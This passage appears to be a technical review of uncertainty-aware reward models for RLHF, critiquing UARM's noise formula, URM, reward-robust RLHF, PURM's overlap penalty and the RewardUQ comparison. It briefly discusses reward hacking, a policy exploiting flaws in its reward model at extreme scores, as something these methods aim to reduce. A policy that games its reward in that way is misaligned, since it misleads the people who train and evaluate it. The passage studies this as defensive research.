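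The last column corrects what looks like an error in the noise formula. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre, so the standard deviation is half the width divided by $z$. Pan and colleagues divide the full width, which doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the variance.

Because of this mistake, the policy can learn almost nothing from a group in which most of the variation in scores is real. Suppose the true rewards in a group have variance $S$ and the errors add $N$, so that the scores have variance $S+N$. Subtracting $N$ would leave $S$, but UARM subtracts $4N$, which leaves $S-3N$. Once $N$ exceeds $S/3$, $g^2$ falls to the tiny constant and every advantage is close to zero.

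Pan and colleagues also say that the formula reduces to ordinary GRPO when every response in a group has the same noise $v$. Ignoring $\zeta$, and assuming that $v$ is smaller than $s^2$, we get

$$\tilde A_i = \sqrt{1-\frac{v}{s^2}}\;A_i,$$

so the reduction holds only up to a factor. If noise makes up half of the observed variance, the factor is 0.71. It also differs between groups, so changing the learning rate cannot absorb it. Smaller updates for groups whose scores are mostly noise seem desirable, but they make this a different method from GRPO.

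### When a wide interval is not measurement error

Even with the formula corrected, training still favours responses like B. UARM uses medians as rewards, which are 70 for A, 87.5 for B and 55 for C. B's median is higher than its mean because the median isn't affected by how low labeller 3's ratings are. If we treat the three ranges as 90% intervals and use the published formula, the average noise is larger than the variance of the scores, and all three advantages are close to zero. The policy then doesn't learn that A is better than C, although every labeller agrees that it is. The corrected formula, which uses half-widths, gives B an advantage of 0.41 and A an advantage of −0.09.

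The noise model is also questionable for responses on which people agree. It treats a score as the true reward plus an independent error, like a reading from an imprecise thermometer. If that were right, extreme scores would be mostly error and we should shrink them toward the mean. But a well-trained regression model has already shrunk its predictions. If it predicts 74 for many responses, and people's ratings of those responses scatter symmetrically around 74, the best estimate for each is still 74, however wide the scatter. The true rewards then vary more than the predictions, so subtracting noise from the variance of the predictions makes it a worse estimate of the variance of the true rewards.

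Shrinking the scores is easier to justify when the policy has moved away from the training data and the reward model's predictions have become unreliable. But intervals calibrated on old responses may not widen for new ones, and Pan and colleagues list severe distribution shift among the method's limitations.

### What the UARM experiments measured

Pan and colleagues tested whether predictions with narrower intervals are more accurate. They ranked the test responses in three datasets by interval width and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, on the half with the narrowest intervals. A point-estimate model has no widths to rank by, so they evaluated it on random halves.

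| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Strongest rival, most certain half | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM, most certain half | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The gains over random halves are large enough to suggest that the widths are informative. The gains over the strongest competing methods are harder to interpret, because each method selected its own half, and $R^2$ depends on the variance of the scores in that half. The published errors imply that this variance was about 1.9 in UARM's half of UltraFeedback, compared with 3.4 in the random halves. A method can also do well on this test because its predictions are better everywhere, even if its widths are no more informative than another method's.

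The abstract goes further, claiming that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO. The experiments do not support this because they only test score prediction on fixed datasets. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of online training to future work. The abstract also claims better calibration, but none of the three metrics in the comparison ($R^2$, mean squared error and mean absolute error) measures coverage.

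The target was a single score for each response, measuring helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. UltraFeedback's scores come from an AI model, so its intervals don't reflect human disagreement. In the other two datasets, a wide interval could reflect differences between labellers, one labeller's inconsistency, or features of the response that the model predicting the scores failed to detect, and a single score per response isn't enough to distinguish these.

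### Training results from other methods

Three other groups did train policies. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) introduce URM, which predicts a normal distribution for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. They also train three copies of URM and use the largest gap between the copies' scores to detect responses that the model may score unreliably, which they then filter out.

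Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, train one reward model with five heads, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation. Their objective is a weighted compromise of the kind that Xu and Mannor studied:

$$J_\lambda = \lambda\,J_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{worst case}}.$$

The nominal reward is that of the head with the smallest standard deviation, and the worst case is the lowest reward from the five heads. At $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary training on a point estimate.

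*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary comparisons to fit a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward, averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both distributions. The model, PURM, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the mean.

| Method | Point-estimate baseline | Measure | Baseline | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
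| URM, starting from Skywork | Same model without a predicted spread | RewardBench | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| URM, starting from FsfairX | Same model without a predicted spread | RewardBench | 88.3 | 89.9 |
| Reward-robust RLHF, $\lambda=0.4$ | Nominal reward only | Average benchmark accuracy after 800 steps | – | +2.42% |
| PURM | Bradley–Terry | Highest win rate against GPT-4o | 49.1% | 54.7% |

URM's gains probably do not come from modelling how preferences vary. In the version with these scores, training draws a random reward from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the label $R$. Averaged over the random draw, this loss is

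$$(\mu-R)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest when the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ is zero, even if labellers disagree completely. The spread that remains after training might still be useful as a sign of unfamiliarity, since the model has had fewer chances to shrink it for unusual inputs. Lou and colleagues also tried maximum likelihood, which does give the model a reason to learn the spread. That version scored 91.7 and 87.6, slightly below the models without a predicted spread.

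Discarding uncertain rewards reportedly improved policies trained with PPO and with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of responses. This fits the idea that interval width can be used to identify bad training data, whatever the width represents.

Yan and colleagues' gains over the nominal reward grew during training. At $\lambda=0.4$, average accuracy was 0.99% higher after 200 steps and 2.42% higher after 800. At $\lambda=0.6$, the gains were 1.40% and 2.03%. Their benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the results show that caution helped the policy keep its abilities, but they are weak evidence of whether people preferred its answers.

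On 12 of 16 benchmarks, training on the lowest of the five rewards gave better results than training on the highest. One proposed explanation is that a prompt usually has several good answers, so a policy that misses one because of a low score can still find another, while a high score for a bad answer trains it to give that answer.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all the rewards with random numbers, and found that training on the lowest of five damaged the policy less than training on a single one. They attribute this to the narrower spread of the minimum, which has a standard deviation of 0.67 if each number has a standard deviation of 1. GRPO would cancel this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the group, so a safeguard that works with PPO may do nothing with GRPO.

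When Sun and colleagues tested Yan and colleagues' reward model in their own training setup, the policy's win rate peaked at 40.7%, compared with 49.1% for Bradley–Terry. They also trained policies on ensembles of five Bradley–Terry models. The win rate reached 50.3% with the lowest of the five rewards, 47.8% with the average minus a variance penalty, and 47.0% with the average alone. Accounting for uncertainty therefore does not reliably beat a point estimate, and the results depend heavily on the method.

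### PURM's measure of uncertainty

PURM's gain of 5.6 points is the most direct evidence that a predicted spread can improve training. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on prompts from Anthropic's feedback data, and GPT-4o mini compared its responses with GPT-4o's. With PURM, the policy improved for 960 steps, compared with 640 with Bradley–Terry. However, the judge was another AI model, and the reported win rates are each curve's peak, which favours methods whose results fluctuate.

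It is less clear that PURM improves training by avoiding uncertain responses. Sun and colleagues found that penalising the standard deviation worked less well than penalising the overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other recent responses. If two normal distributions have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, variances that add up to $V$, and means that are $d$ apart, their overlap is

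$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{V}}\; e^{-d^2/(4V)}.$$

A response's uncertainty $u$ is its average overlap with the other responses, and its final reward is $\mu - 10u$. As an invented example, suppose the other responses' means are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and each response has a predicted standard deviation of 1.

| Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Average overlap | Final reward |
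|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.26 | −6.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −7.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.44 | −4.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.4 |

The penalty is largest for typical responses. A response with an extremely high score gets a small penalty, even though we would expect reward hacking at such scores. A response with ten times the usual standard deviation also gets a smaller penalty than an ordinary one, because its distribution is too flat to overlap much with the rest. After the penalty, the very bad response in the first row ranks above the average one. Doubling all the means and standard deviations would correct that ranking, but the highest scores would still get small penalties.

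Sun and colleagues support their measure by showing that average overlap is higher for datasets on law, mathematics and foreign languages than for ordinary chat. The model may be unsure about unfamiliar subjects, or it may give all the responses in those datasets similar scores, which raises the overlap even if each predicted spread is small. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing PURM with a penalty on typical scores that ignores the predicted spread.

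### Comparing estimates of uncertainty

Most of these groups tested only one method of estimating uncertainty, each in its own setup. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four methods under the same conditions. One trains 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model, and another trains eight sets of small adjustments to the language model itself. A third randomly switches off parts of one model and repeats the prediction 20 times. The fourth calculates the uncertainty in the weights of a single final layer.

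The researchers turn each estimate into an interval and call a prediction confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap, which is the rule for an interval order. Their main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. All of a point-estimate model's predictions count as confident, so one with 80% accuracy scores 0.40. A model with the same accuracy scores 0.46 if its predictions are confident and correct on 50% of pairs, confident and wrong on 5%, and not confident on the rest.

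No method was best in every setting. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Since most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, some reported differences between uncertainty methods may reflect how well each method suited its starting model.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so two reward models in an ensemble can agree on every comparison while one gives scores 10 points higher. The standard deviation of their scores would then be 7.1 for every response. A penalty based on it would do no harm in GRPO, because it would lower every score in the group by the same amount, but a filter might discard all the data. The researchers therefore add a term to the loss that keeps the scores near zero.

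*RewardUQ* also tests whether the bounds on preference probabilities are correct. This test penalises bounds only when the observed frequencies fall outside them, so a model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would incur no penalty. Such a model would not do well on the main score, because none of its predictions would be confident.

The researchers deliberately left policy training out of the comparison to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning. The comparison also does not cover disagreement about a response. The researchers assume that every response has one true reward, so their intervals, like the confidence intervals of Liu, Lu and Sun, describe only what the model has not yet learned.

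### Weighting pairs by agreement

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) starts from conflicting labels instead of a model's uncertainty. Its method, reliability-guided preference optimisation, estimates each labeller's reliability, infers a true label for each pair, and gives more weight to pairs on which labellers agree. The paper contrasts this with methods such as DPO, which treat unanimous and contested pairs identically, and reports better results than widely used baselines on alignment benchmarks.

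For the invented labels, this kind of weighting would teach the policy mainly that A is better than C, which all six sessions support. This is sensible if labellers disagree because some are careless, but a consistent minority taste counts as error, as it does in the rationality scores of Liu, Lu and Sun.

Estimating reliability can make this worse. Suppose a method first takes the majority ranking, B over A over C, as correct. Labeller 3 agrees with it on only one of the three pairs, so the method might conclude that this labeller is right a third of the time and treat each of their votes as evidence for the opposite preference. If the other two labellers are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their votes give odds of 16 to 1 that B is better than A, and labeller 3's vote for A would raise the odds to 32 to 1. Limiting each labeller's estimated reliability to at least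 one half would prevent this, but the method would still ignore labeller 3's votes.

A weight can also depend on the individual responses in a pair. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate how reliable each response is, and weights the pair accordingly. It outperformed standard baselines but did about as well as methods that estimate the uncertainty of the preference itself, so estimating reliability for each response has no clear advantage yet.

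If a developer had separate estimates of the variation across labellers and across sessions, they could treat the two differently in training. Session noise and the reward model's own uncertainty are reasons to give a score less weight, because they make it less informative. Stable disagreement between labellers is a reason to change the reward, for example by subtracting a penalty, but only if the developer wants to protect people in labeller 3's position. Nearly all of B's variance comes from stable disagreement, so a developer who only wants the highest average rating should leave B's weight almost unchanged. Nobody seems to have trained a policy this way, and doing so would require repeat labels, which most preference datasets lack.
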